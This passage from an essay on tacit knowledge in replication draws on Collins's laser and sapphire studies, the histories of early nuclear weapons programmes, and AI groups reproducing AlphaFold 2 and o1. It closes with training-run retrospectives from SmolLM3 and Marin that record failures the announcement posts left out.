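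In 2021 Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained "very good information" about how to build the laser, but his 1974 article describes the early papers as insufficient. If the information was good, the failures show a limit of written instructions, but if researchers were withholding details, some of the failures show only what happens when people follow incomplete instructions. The 1974 interviews suggest that both secrecy and the limits of written instructions played a part. We can't tell how much each contributed from the need for visits, because a visit could reveal a secret as easily as an unnoticed habit.

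A really complete set of instructions would be a better test. Collins mentions a later article on the double-discharge laser that included scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory decided to build from it, its staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call they decided to use graphite electrodes instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. Collins did not yet know whether their laser would work. The call shows how quickly readers want to talk to an author, though the authors could presumably have printed the answers they gave.

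A footnote weakens the case for contact a little further. Collins mentions that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with the double-discharge laser, to support the point that someone could reinvent the device without reading about it. Grimbledon is an imperfect example, because he also counts it among the laboratories that learned by contact. Still, a group with enough skill and equipment may reach much the same result independently. People who infer from failed copies that a leader's knowledge is out of reach tend to overlook this possibility.

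Collins warned that the case was "probably untypically suitable" for illustrating his thesis. The field was so new that scientists had not absorbed its habits as students, and the important details were visible in the hardware. Because he chose the case for those reasons, his study of seven laboratories can show how copying fails, but not how often it fails in science generally.

### The sapphire measurement

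A material's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. The designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they add less noise at the frequencies where a wave might appear. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire at room temperature could reach a Q of 400 million. According to Collins, laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russian claim.

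The standard formula for a decaying vibration gives a sense of these numbers. If a crystal vibrates at frequency *f* and starts with amplitude A₀, its amplitude after time *t* is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q).

The crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the amplitude halves in about 37 minutes if Q is 4 × 10⁸, but in less than 5 minutes if Q is 5 × 10⁷.

To measure Q, the experimenters hung a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, clamped the ends above it, and pumped the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal ringing with an electric field, switched the field off and watched the vibration fade with a laser. The difficulty is that energy also leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. These losses add up:

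1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(apparatus).

Suppose a crystal is capable of a quality factor of 4 × 10⁸ and a laboratory measures 5 × 10⁷. The apparatus then accounts for seven-eighths of the lost energy, and the measurement mostly reflects the suspension rather than the sapphire. Nearly all mistakes lower the result, so a low reading could mean either poor sapphire or poor technique.

In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tested it on 20 suspensions, taking several measurements with each. The highest Q was about 2 × 10⁷. They wrote to Checkhov, who checked the Moscow notebooks and told them that this piece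 was not as good as he had said.

He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece. The group worked with him for 90 hours in one week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such measurement outside Russia. They got a similar result from sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on special Russian crystals, as some Westerners had suspected. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian present. These results confirmed that sapphire could have a far higher Q than earlier Western measurements had suggested, but they did not confirm the full figure of 4 × 10⁸.

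### What Checkhov did differently

The table lists the main things the Glasgow group learned by watching Checkhov work. Collins describes the practices, and the last column is an inference from his descriptions.

| Practice | Glasgow before the visits | Checkhov | Could a paper have explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for about two and a half hours before each measurement | Halved the time, accepted a worse vacuum, and saved the best vacuum for final runs | Yes, in a sentence |
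| Length of the suspension | Similar to the length planned for a full-size detector | As short as possible, so that the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal | Yes, in a sentence |
| Material | Steel piano wire | Very fine Chinese silk for most runs, with polished tungsten in reserve for a final measurement | Yes for the silk; only partly for how to polish the tungsten |
| Grease | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own skin | Yes for the substance; only roughly for the amount |
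| Persistence | Tended to accept a value that came up several times in a morning | Went on for days, changing the settings by tiny amounts | Partly, by reporting how many runs it took |

Two of these items had been in print for years in a book by the Moscow group, but readers had no reason to take them literally. The book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, which a reader could easily take as a simplified sketch.

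The grease has become the best-known part of the story. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that it worked only for people with the right skin, so their notebooks recorded whose grease they had used. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) presents this trick as the full explanation. Collins considers it less important, since Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably, and the clamp, the thread and patience also mattered.

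Collins saw one run give a slightly lower result than expected. The experimenter thought there had been too little grease and said he could "sort of tell" from the band it left on the crystal. This is the closest the story comes to knowledge that cannot be written down. Even here, someone could perhaps have weighed the grease or photographed good and bad bands, though nobody needed to once the Glasgow group had learned to judge it by eye. Collins found no sign that Moscow had passed on any of the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, which people use without knowing how, because the two groups already shared the same broad scientific language.

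The sapphire case does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Between the failures and the success, the group changed its technique, received better thread, tried a different crystal and worked much harder. The repeat at Stanford makes it likely that the technique mattered, but no one can say which part mattered most. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently confirmed the Russian results with a tungsten wire, so success probably did not require an exchange of visits with Moscow.

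### Trust as a product of contact

The 1998 visits also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were correct, although they had not seen a high measurement. At first, this conviction mattered more than the technique. They kept believing the results through months of failure, even when Checkhov told them that he had given them the wrong piece of sapphire. In a disputed field, critics would have treated that explanation as a feeble excuse.

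The group's leader could not say exactly why he trusted Checkhov, but he mentioned sitting at the apparatus while Checkhov predicted, correctly, that one change would help and another would make things worse. Before the visits, Western physicists had only indirect evidence for judging the claim. They knew Braginsky's reputation, and the claim broke no law of physics, but few of them had close ties with Russian laboratories, and Braginsky had once disagreed publicly with a famous American experimenter in a dispute that was never fully settled.

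Trust determined how long the group would keep trying. Collins quotes a physicist who used to build another type of laser, which took great patience to get going: "Once you know it will go you can do it." In Glasgow, confidence in the result came before the successful repetition and made it possible, although people usually think of repetition as the source of that confidence.

This part of the story may apply less well to language models. Anyone can pay to use a closed company's model and see what it does, so competitors can believe the result is real without visiting the company. But they cannot tell from the outside whether a particular method produced it. If a company reports that one change in training gave a large improvement, a rival that fails to reproduce it faces the same choice as Glasgow did in 1998.

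### Reporting how hard it was

Collins therefore proposed that scientific papers, which describe successful procedures as if they had been effortless, include a few lines on how hard the result was to get. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and a new sample now takes around 7 two-hour runs, with a range from 1 to 13. He called this a second-order measure of skill because it describes how difficult the skill is without describing the skill itself.

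A simple calculation shows the value of such a note. Suppose that each run by a beginner has a 1 in 165 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 20 runs is then

1 − (164/165)²⁰ ≈ 0.11.

A laboratory that fails 20 times has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the claim is true. A laboratory that instead believed each run had a 1 in 7 chance of success would expect to fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time, and it might reasonably conclude that the claim was false. Real runs are not independent, because people learn from their failures, but the two laboratories would still draw different conclusions from the same 20 results.

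The proposal would take authors very little effort, since they need to count only their attempts. Readers would still not learn what to do with the grease. Collins also admitted that such a statement would look like weakness under current conventions, which is probably why few authors volunteer one.

### Replication in psychology

Scientists now share far more than they did in 1971, so the old cases might exaggerate the problem. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, checked Collins's observations against 16 recent Dutch projects, most of them in psychology, that tried to repeat well-known studies. They interviewed the 16 lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, observed the work in six of the projects and analysed about 200 documents.

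Many of the researchers began with the view that Collins had criticised, expecting to follow the original procedure step by step. One thought it would be easy because the tasks were already in a computer program. They found that instructions were vague or missing, and many had to ask the original authors. One researcher called the original paper "pretty good" but said her team could not have repeated its analysis without talking to its authors. Even protocols from recent projects run on open-science principles needed explaining. One laboratory manager went through a protocol with its authors in a video meeting.

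E-mails and meetings closed most of these gaps, which suggests that the authors could have written the answers down if they had foreseen the questions. Experimenters, however, had to learn some skills through practice. In one study an assistant had to be "strict and cold" enough to make participants feel stressed, and she learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also put trainees through the procedure as participants, so they would know how it felt. Another researcher told a trainee that she had to get a feel for the eye-tracking equipment, and gave her three telephone numbers in case it went wrong.

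Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also revise parts of Collins's account. Collins had found that scientists repeat an experiment closely only when they doubt it, but several of the researchers they studied wanted to strengthen a result or measure it more precisely. Collins had also described arguments that break out after the results are in. The Dutch teams tried to have those arguments beforehand, by registering what they would do and what would count as success. One team was repeating a study that had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted. The team debated whether 50% or 75% would be enough, and settled on 75% partly because they thought reviewers would prefer it.

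Registration did not end all disagreement. A study across several laboratories narrowly missed its own criteria, and members of the team argued over how to describe a result that some considered strongly favourable. Psychology also has no sign of success as clear as the smoking wall. When a replication fails, the team may have missed something important, or the original effect may have been a fluke, and several researchers were reluctant to say which. A failure to copy is good evidence of missing know-how only when people have independent reason to believe the original worked.

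### How hard procedures become routine

Collins named four ways difficult procedures become routine: contact, better theory, the spread of skill that is still tacit, and turnkey methods. The Glasgow group learned about short suspensions and rough vacuums through contact. Nature mentions a journal that asks scientists to film their techniques, which could convey some such details without a visit.

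Better theory helped people copy the laser. Once builders knew that inductance mattered, they could write "keep the lead short" in a paper, and readers no longer had to copy the metal frame without knowing its purpose. Tacit skill could also spread without a better manual, since the Glasgow physicist who repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford could have trained people there.

Collins believed that the sapphire measurement was already moving towards a turnkey method. The TEA laser had gone further. Two Canadian firms bought rights to versions of it and began to manufacture them, using engineers' drawings and continuing advice from the inventors. One British laboratory that had failed to build its own laser bought one.

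All four routes imply that an advantage based on tacit knowledge shrinks with time, but at very different speeds. British laboratories had working TEA lasers within a few years of the announcement, while the sapphire measurement took about twenty years to repeat. Many people were trying to build the laser, and its inventors were willing to travel. One calculated that he covered 86,000 miles in the first year, and the demands on his time halted his own development programme. For the sapphire measurement, laboratories in Moscow and the West had weak ties and exchanged few visits, and Western researchers repeated the result only when two groups spent weeks in the same room.

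An advantage can also persist while every part of it decays. Collins expected that as long as science develops, new experiments will keep passing through a stage in which nobody fully understands them. Suppose that a leading laboratory makes *g* useful unwritten discoveries a year, and that its rivals learn a fraction *d* of the outstanding ones each year. The stock that only the leader holds then settles at about

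g/d.

If the leading laboratory makes 10 discoveries a year and rivals annually learn half of those they don't yet know, it stays 20 discoveries ahead. If they learn only a twentieth, it stays 200 ahead. In both cases rivals eventually learn each discovery, but the lead lasts because the laboratory keeps making new ones. The size of the lead depends as much on how fast knowledge leaks as on how fast the laboratory learns.

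## Case histories of outsiders rebuilding secret technology

The physicists who copied the laser and the sapphire measurement could usually visit somebody who had succeeded, but a country that wants a rival's weapon or a company that wants a rival's model generally can't. It knows that somebody has made the thing work, and it may have a stolen document or a few hints from a conference talk. If outsiders succeed anyway, contact with the originators was not necessary. The time and money the outsiders spend then give a rough estimate of what it takes to make up for whatever they lacked.

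### From physics to a working bomb

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied nuclear weapons, the most closely guarded example, in a 1995 article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They drew on histories of the wartime American project and later programmes. They also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, asking only unclassified questions about how designers work.

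The American laboratory at Los Alamos opened in 1943 to build an atomic bomb. Lectures for its first recruits show that the basic idea was already known, and some physicists thought the rest would be easy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, wrote in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones might solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

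Some of this growth had ordinary causes. The laboratory took over purification work that planners had expected to place elsewhere, and in 1944 an unexpected measurement forced it to abandon one design. But much of the extra work was engineering that nobody had expected to be hard. The physicists understood the theory well but had little idea how much they would have to learn to apply it. The planners had assumed, for instance, that the armed forces could supply one major component ready-made, but the laboratory ended up designing and testing it.

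### How long later states took

The first people to build nuclear weapons had no earlier design to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if written knowledge were enough, a later state with the physics, the materials and a detailed description should have found building a weapon straightforward. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five nuclear states. "Contact" means personal contact with people who had already designed a successful weapon.

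| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years taken | Contact? | Tried to copy an earlier design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence that it did |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence that it did |

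The Soviet Union had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. When their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later wrote that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments despite Fuchs's information. He had an obvious reason to play down the help of spies, but the four years the project took are some evidence for his account. The documents did let the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

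Britain had sent a mission of some twenty people to Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, former members of the mission wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not taken part in everything the laboratory did, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

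The British also failed to make an exact copy. They thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb, so they changed the assembly procedure, which led them to change the design twice. A team that trains a published model on different processors faces a similar problem, because one change tends to force others.

Pakistan had a more complete recipe, if American officials are right that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked. But one official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean the first cake will come out, and Pakistan took several years to master the design.

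Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952, and its staff had access to the documents at Los Alamos and to the national stock of material. Its first two tests failed, and it had no success until 1955. *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, uses the case to show that able people with full access to classified information can still fail for lack of experience. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying out new materials. Its failures therefore show that innovation is difficult, and they are weak evidence about whether its staff could have built an existing design from the files.

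### What the delays include

To price the missing knowledge, one would need to know

cost of missing knowledge = (what the outsider spent) − (what a fully informed team with the same resources would have spent).

The nuclear histories show how long each state took to build a bomb, but not how long a team that already knew everything would have taken. That time must also have been long, because even such a team would have had to build an industry to produce the fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they cannot separate the time spent on design from the time spent on production, and that urgency and money also affected how long each state took. Britain had more contact with the original designers than the Soviet Union did but still took a year longer, partly because it had fewer resources and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. Even a good estimate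 of the delay caused by missing knowledge would not distinguish secrets from skills or from details that nobody had written down.

Iraq's nuclear programme, which international inspectors examined in detail after the 1991 Gulf War, is a closer test of whether purchases can replace skill. Since the 1970s Iraq had collected the open literature and bought computers, software and specialised equipment from Western companies, but it had not produced a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that the lack of skilled personnel was the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel". But an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also disabled a reactor and forced the Iraqis onto a harder route, so the shortage of skill explains only part of the delay.

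The "No" entries in the contact column can also mislead. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreign experts for significant work, but many sent their own first generation of scientists abroad to train. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Most of this training was in civilian technology. These scientists may never have met a weapons designer, but they had learned related skills in person, which probably left them less to reinvent.

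Carrigan also gives a rare estimate of the damage done by one missing piece of knowledge. Iranian engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but theirs kept destroying themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians were omitting a simple precaution during assembly. By then they had lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work to a problem that an experienced colleague could have explained in a sentence.

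### Whether a craft can disappear

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that skills decay when nobody practises them, even if the documents survive in archives. If every state stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, people who wanted them back could not simply follow the old drawings. They would have to reinvent part of the craft, and might end up with a somewhat different one. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons.

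They thought so because designers told them in interviews that computer programs only approximate a real explosion, so somebody has to judge how far to trust them. The designers said people learn this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. According to Dennis, an American laboratory needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and the country had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, some older staff left and the rest came to trust their programs more. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

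Many of the weapon designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed opposed a permanent ban on testing, so they had an interest in arguing that only tests preserve judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered. A more serious limitation is that most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. Simpler designs tolerate larger errors and may require less judgement.

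The article also admits that rebuilding would be easier than inventing. Everyone would know that the weapons had once worked and roughly which approaches had succeeded, and the civilian nuclear industry would have kept some of the skills alive. "Uninvention" therefore seems too strong a word for what would mostly be a delay. Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", because it will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it.

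### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible nuclear bomb design using only public sources. Intelligence analysts had begun to worry about the "Nth country", whichever unknown state might be next to build a bomb, and the laboratory wanted to find out how far outsiders could get. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

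New documents about the project released by the National Security Archive (2025) show how carefully the organisers tried to prevent the kind of accidental teaching that happens during a laboratory visit. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would reveal whether an idea was good. They finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the laboratory's account, eventually told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

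The physicists were only partly isolated. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that they could describe a test they wanted, and anonymous weapons designers would calculate the result and send it back. The designers gave no advice, but they provided reliable feedback that a real Nth country would have had to get from its own experiments.

Historians have also disagreed about whether the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, cited the laboratory's own critique. Two reviewers wrote that their detailed calculations disagreed with the group's figures and that the group's confidence in the predicted explosive power seemed unwarranted. Censors had removed most of the surrounding text, and Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of success. Newer documents weaken that conclusion. A State Department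 notice called the design workable, and Frank said at official briefings that the experiment had succeeded. Nobody built the device, so these are still expert opinions about a calculation.

The paper design shows that by the mid-1960s a few able physicists could work out from published science, without talking to any designer, much of what Los Alamos had struggled to discover during the war. They had two decades of new literature on explosives and reactors that Los Alamos had lacked. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

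The design does not show that the three could have made the bomb. Wellerstein points out that producing the material, shaping the parts and assembling the device safely are much larger jobs than designing it. The project's own estimates included $60 million for production facilities, running costs of about $10 million a year and several hundred employees. Nautilus concludes that limited access to material, rather than a lack of know-how, held countries back. The experiment cannot establish this because it did not test manufacturing skill. In an equivalent AI exercise, three good graduates would write a complete training plan, and staff at a leading laboratory would estimate how well the model would perform. This would show how much of the recipe was already public, but not whether the graduates could keep a cluster running.

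### Knowing that it can be done

Dobson thought his group's big advantage over the wartime physicists was knowing that a bomb could work. Several governments changed their plans after learning the same thing. The Soviet Union had a small research project until the Americans used the bomb in 1945, then made it a top priority. In France, many people believed that only a superpower could manage a bomb programme. Britain's test in 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself two years later.

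A calculation shows why a demonstration has this effect. Suppose a project would cost $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. A sponsor who gives it a 10% chance of success expects a return of $5 million and turns it down. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 50%, the expected return is $25 million and the project goes ahead, although nobody has explained how to do it.

The hydrogen bomb offers some support for the idea that followers move faster when they know a technology is feasible. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, partly because of doubts about whether early designs could work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, but France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suspected that moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb required less tacit knowledge than building the first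 atomic bomb, which would make the step quicker for followers whatever they believed about its feasibility.

A demonstration usually reveals more than the fact that something is possible. After 1945, official American publications disclosed which broad approaches had succeeded, so a later programme could concentrate on one and avoid the expense of pursuing the others. Proof and partial disclosure also helped researchers trying to catch up with two well-known AI systems.

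### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in late 2020. DeepMind described its general approach at the CASP conference but did not publish the method until the following July.

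*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how a mainly academic team led from the University of Washington tried to match AlphaFold 2. The team knew five features of the system from a conference. AlphaFold 2 read the aligned sequences of related proteins directly instead of a statistical summary of them. It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of its input. It passed information back and forth between a representation of the sequence and a representation of the distances within the protein. It also refined the positions of the atoms, and its developers trained all these parts together.

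This outline left open how to connect the parts, so the team tried many arrangements. Their first successful version had two connected tracks, for sequence and distance, and clearly beat their own earlier program, which had ranked second to AlphaFold 2 in the contest. Accuracy improved again when they added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, which AlphaFold 2 did not process alongside the other two, and they called the result RoseTTAFold. Their processors had too little memory to train on whole large proteins, so they trained on separate pieces of each chain. They later found that combining predictions from such pieces was more accurate than predicting the whole structure at once. Like the British bomb-makers, they had tried to match an existing success and ended up with a different design.

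The RoseTTAFold paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's, about seven months after the contest. The program was already working by mid-May, when an independent service began testing it on new structures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the two systems using scores read off a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper. On a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%.

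Missing knowledge may not explain all of that gap. Baek and colleagues mention their limited hardware and the possibility that DeepMind had better architectures or training objectives. They also note that DeepMind reported running several processors for days to make a single prediction. One version of RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one processor for most proteins, after a search of about an hour and a half.

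Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, compared with 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. The first estimate is based on 64 processors running for four weeks at an assumed speed. The same chips have units for multiplying matrices that are about four times as fast. If the team used those units at the same efficiency, the estimate would rise to nearly 6 × 10²¹, more than for AlphaFold 2. It is therefore unclear which run was larger, and neither estimate includes earlier experiments.

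The four-week run helps put an upper limit on the time lost to the missing details. Even with DeepMind's full method, the team would have had to train a model, which leaves about six of the seven months for everything else, including testing alternatives, checking the results and writing the paper. For a group that already led the academic field, having the unpublished details of AlphaFold 2 would have saved at most about half a year and added some accuracy.

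### Following o1

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time per problem. The company did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, along with a paper explaining the approach.

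Epoch AI counts R1 among several models that followed o1 within months, and describes DeepSeek as close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. How much DeepSeek rediscovered is less clear. In early 2024, months before o1 appeared, the company had published its main reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question and rewards the better ones. DeepSeek therefore already had an important part of the method and experienced people to use it, and o1 may mainly have shown that the approach was worth a large investment.

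The four-month interval is also a poor measure of how long the work took. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and competitors may already have been working on similar ideas. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic's staff needed very little from OpenAI beyond the news, but they may have already nearly developed the technique themselves.

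The compute estimates are also easy to misread. Epoch AI puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁵⁻¹ operations and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a tenfold difference. But the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and that the later reasoning training added relatively little, so the comparison is mostly between the two starting models. It provides almost no information about the resources either company used to learn how to train a model to reason, which is what matters here.

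RoseTTAFold is the better evidence of the two because its developers recorded what they knew at the start and what they had to find out. Both cases show that capable groups can follow a leader without access to its staff or full method, but they don't show what a less experienced group would have managed.

### Why the AI cases were fast

The protein researchers tried one network after another and could recover from mistakes easily, since even the final training run used only 64 processors. A weapons programme might wait years for its first full test. Frontier language models fall somewhere in between, since developers can try many ideas on small models, but testing them at full size is expensive. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. Some of that computing must go to new ideas, but the imbalance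 suggests that the two companies still need many experiments to find out what works, even though they can watch the leaders.

Both groups also had a clear target. CASP compares predictions with measured structures, and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers knew quickly whether a change had helped. They would find it harder to match a rival's model at writing, or at tasks that take days and produce results experts disagree about.

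Developers of language models have another advantage that no bomb-maker had, because they can pay to use a rival's model, collect its answers and train on them. Developers trained smaller models from the Qwen family on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. The version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, not far below R1 itself, while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Training these models did not require knowing how to make R1, so a follower's high score is weak evidence that it has reinvented the leader's method. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI doubts that such copying is enough on its own, because a model that reasons well across many tasks probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which its developers have to learn to run.

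People mostly hear about the successful cases, because teams that give up on reproducing a famous result usually publish nothing. Iraq's long failure is well documented only because inspectors examined the programme after a war. Nobody keeps a similar record of the AI developers who tried and failed to match AlphaFold 2 or o1, so the few months that the successful ones took probably understate the usual delay.

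## What logs and retrospectives of training runs record that papers omit

Some AI developers keep logs while a model is training and write retrospectives afterwards, recording what went wrong before they had a model that worked. Comparing these records with the paper or post that announced the model shows what the announcement left out.

Developers of large models began publishing such records around 2022. Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, its counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, in which the engineers on duty noted crashes and attempted repairs. Meta's paper on the model reported that hardware failures had contributed to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The BigScience workshop kept a similar public log for BLOOM, a model of about the same size. In 2024, Meta's report on Llama 3 counted 466 interruptions during 54 days on up to 16,384 processors. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or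 about one every three hours. Such counts show that a team has to expect frequent failures, but not how engineers decide what to do about them. Records from 2025 and 2026 cover those decisions in much more detail.

### Two accounts of SmolLM3

In July 2025 Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The announcement post, *SmolLM3* (2025), promised "the complete recipe" and gave the architecture, hyperparameters and exact data mixtures. It said that training took 24 days on 384 processors. Less than four months later, Hugging Face published *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long guide that describes four problems the post left out.

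Training slowed sharply within hours of the launch. The engineers suspected faulty hardware, and their monitors showed that the slowdown coincided with delays in reading from disk. The full dataset took up 24 terabytes, far more than the test runs had used, and the shared storage system kept moving parts of it elsewhere. The team copied the data onto every machine and kept a spare machine ready with its own copy.

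Smaller slowdowns continued. The engineers still suspected hardware until they found they could reproduce the problem on any single machine. The only remaining difference from the test runs was the planned length. A run set for 3.2 million steps slowed down more than one set for 32,000, because the data loader built an index that grew with the number of steps. The team replaced it with the data loader from its previous model, SmolLM2.

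The loss now looked noisier, which reminded the engineers of a shuffling bug they had found a few years before. They checked the replacement program and saw that it read each document from start to finish, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour.

The relaunched run went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, however, the model's benchmark scores were worse than those of SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same point in training. The loss was still falling and nothing in the logs looked wrong. The team had already tested the changes in architecture and data, so it turned to the few remaining differences in the training software. The most obvious was tensor parallelism, which splits individual blocks of weights between processors. SmolLM3 needed it because the model took up the memory of two processors,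 whereas SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The engineers trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with and without tensor parallelism, and the version with it performed worse.

The cause was a single line of code. Before training starts, a program fills the weights with random numbers, which it generates from a starting value called a seed. Both processors were using the same seed. If each one held four weights from a block of eight, the block would have started out as

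a b c d | a b c d

instead of eight independent numbers. The model could still learn, but less efficiently. The engineers gave each processor its own seed and restarted from the beginning. The restart and debugging took

(384 processors × 3 days + 192 processors × 4 days) × 24 = 46,080 GPU-hours,

where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor.

The team missed the bug in earlier tests because it had used tensor parallelism in all its experiments at 3 billion weights, so every model it compared was faulty. Those comparisons could show which data mixture was better, but not that all the models were worse than they should have been. Hugging Face found the problem because it had kept intermediate checkpoints of an earlier model, SmolLM2. A newcomer with the same code but no earlier model would have had less reason to suspect a bug.

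The post's figures imply about 221,000 GPU-hours. The playbook gives a total of 437,760, which covers a 30-day main run, allowing for downtime, as well as debugging and more than 100 small experiments. A team that budgeted from the post would have had about half the compute Hugging Face used.

A reader commenting on the July post asked why such a small model needed to be split across two processors. One author replied that the model did not fit on one and that splitting it had little effect on speed. This answered the question but didn't mention the bug, which the team had already fixed. The company later published a full account, so it probably wasn't hiding the bug. Another team writing its own training program could still make the same mistake.

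### One loss spike, step by step

Marin is an open project that publishes its experiments while they are running. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion weights by scaling up the recipe for its earlier 8-billion-weight model. Marin's retrospective and a shorter report written closer to the time describe how a series of loss spikes, or sudden jumps in prediction error, nearly ruined the run.

Marin's engineers first had to decide whether the loss spikes mattered. For about 70,000 steps the loss spiked more often than it had for the smaller model, but it always recovered quickly. Marin had posted the loss curve publicly. Some outsiders said the run was doomed, others were unsure, and some people the team trusted said it was probably fine. The model was also performing far better than Marin's other models for the compute it had used, so the team let the run continue.

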